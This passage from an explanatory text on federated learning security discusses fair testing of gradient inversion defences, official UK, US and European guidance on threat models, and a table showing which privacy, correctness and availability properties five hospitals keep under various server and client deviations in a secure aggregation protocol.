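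*Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025), a review of gradient inversion attacks, cites *Gradient obfuscation gives a false sense of security in federated learning*. A fair test gives the attacker the defence's code and settings and withholds only the keys and random numbers. It should also include a run without the defence, to confirm that the attack works. By this standard, the test of SLVR against an attacker who knew the defence is stronger evidence than Carletti and colleagues' test of their detection method, which included no such attacker.

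### Official guidance on threat models

Government guidance on this subject is still general. In August 2024, the UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the same article, which NIST titled *Implementation Challenges in Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning*. It says that it is often very difficult to predict whether attackers will be honest but curious, fully malicious or something in between, and that a wrong guess can leave a system poorly defended. It advises developers to identify the most important risks of their deployment and include every attacker capability associated with those risks in the threat model.

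The article also interviews winners of a British and American competition for privacy technology. Xiaowei Huang and Yi Dong of the University of Liverpool say there is still no formal model for describing different assumptions, which makes defences hard to compare. Mat Weldon of the UK's Office for National Statistics says designing a new system is easier than attacking it to find its weaknesses, because each custom system has many parts that need separate testing. Michael Fenton of Trūata had seen small flaws in the overall design lead to privacy breaches, typically because developers added privacy protection to an existing system. These are practitioners' opinions, but they support testing the whole system even if the aggregation protocol has a security proof.

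Weldon also predicted that common protocols would emerge, as they had for online commerce. The two internet drafts start to provide such protocols, though they cover only the collection of statistics, not all of federated training.

The European Data Protection Supervisor and the Spanish Data Protection Agency (2025), in their TechDispatch on *Federated Learning*, warn organisations not to assume that updates or finished models are anonymous. An organisation should check at the start of a project whether anyone could extract information about an individual from what the parties exchange. The hospitals need to answer this question separately for a semi-honest and a malicious server. The two agencies also say that reconstructing the original data may be impossible in most cases. That claim fits the evidence on semi-honest attacks on images better than the evidence on crafted models.

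The publication suggests looking for unusual updates to defend against poisoning, and using secure aggregation to defend against leaks. The hospitals cannot simply combine the two, because secure aggregation also hides unusual updates. The publication describes the technology and does not represent the Supervisor's official policy.

### The questions applied to five hospitals

Suppose the five hospitals choose the malicious variant of the 2017 protocol with a threshold of 4, and have exchanged their public keys in the contract. In the table below, "holds" means that the hospitals keep the property despite the deviation. Correctness means that they do not accept a wrong result, so it can hold even if they receive no result.

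| Deviation | Privacy | Correctness | Availability | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, but hospital E analyses the shared model | May fail | Holds | Holds | Noise in the updates |
| The server lies about who dropped out | Holds | Fails, since it can leave out one hospital | Fails if the hospitals notice and stop | Several servers, most of them honest |
| The server colludes with two hospitals | Holds for a sum of at least two honest updates | Fails | Fails | Several servers, most of them honest |
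| The server colludes with three hospitals | May fail | Fails | Fails | A threshold of 5, which allows no dropouts |
| The server announces a false total | Holds for that sum | Fails | Fails | Commitments to the updates |
| The server sends the hospitals different models | Fails | Fails | Holds | Comparing hashes of the models |
| The server sends everyone the same crafted model | May fail | Fails | Holds | Computing each model from verified totals |
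| The server stops responding | Holds | Holds | Fails | Several servers, most of them honest |
| Hospital E sends a wrong share | Holds | Fails | Fails | Shares that anyone can check |
| Hospital E submits a false update | Holds | Holds for the sum, fails for the model | Holds | A size limit, which reduces the damage |
| Two hospitals disconnect | Holds | Holds | Fails | A threshold of 3, which allows no collusion |
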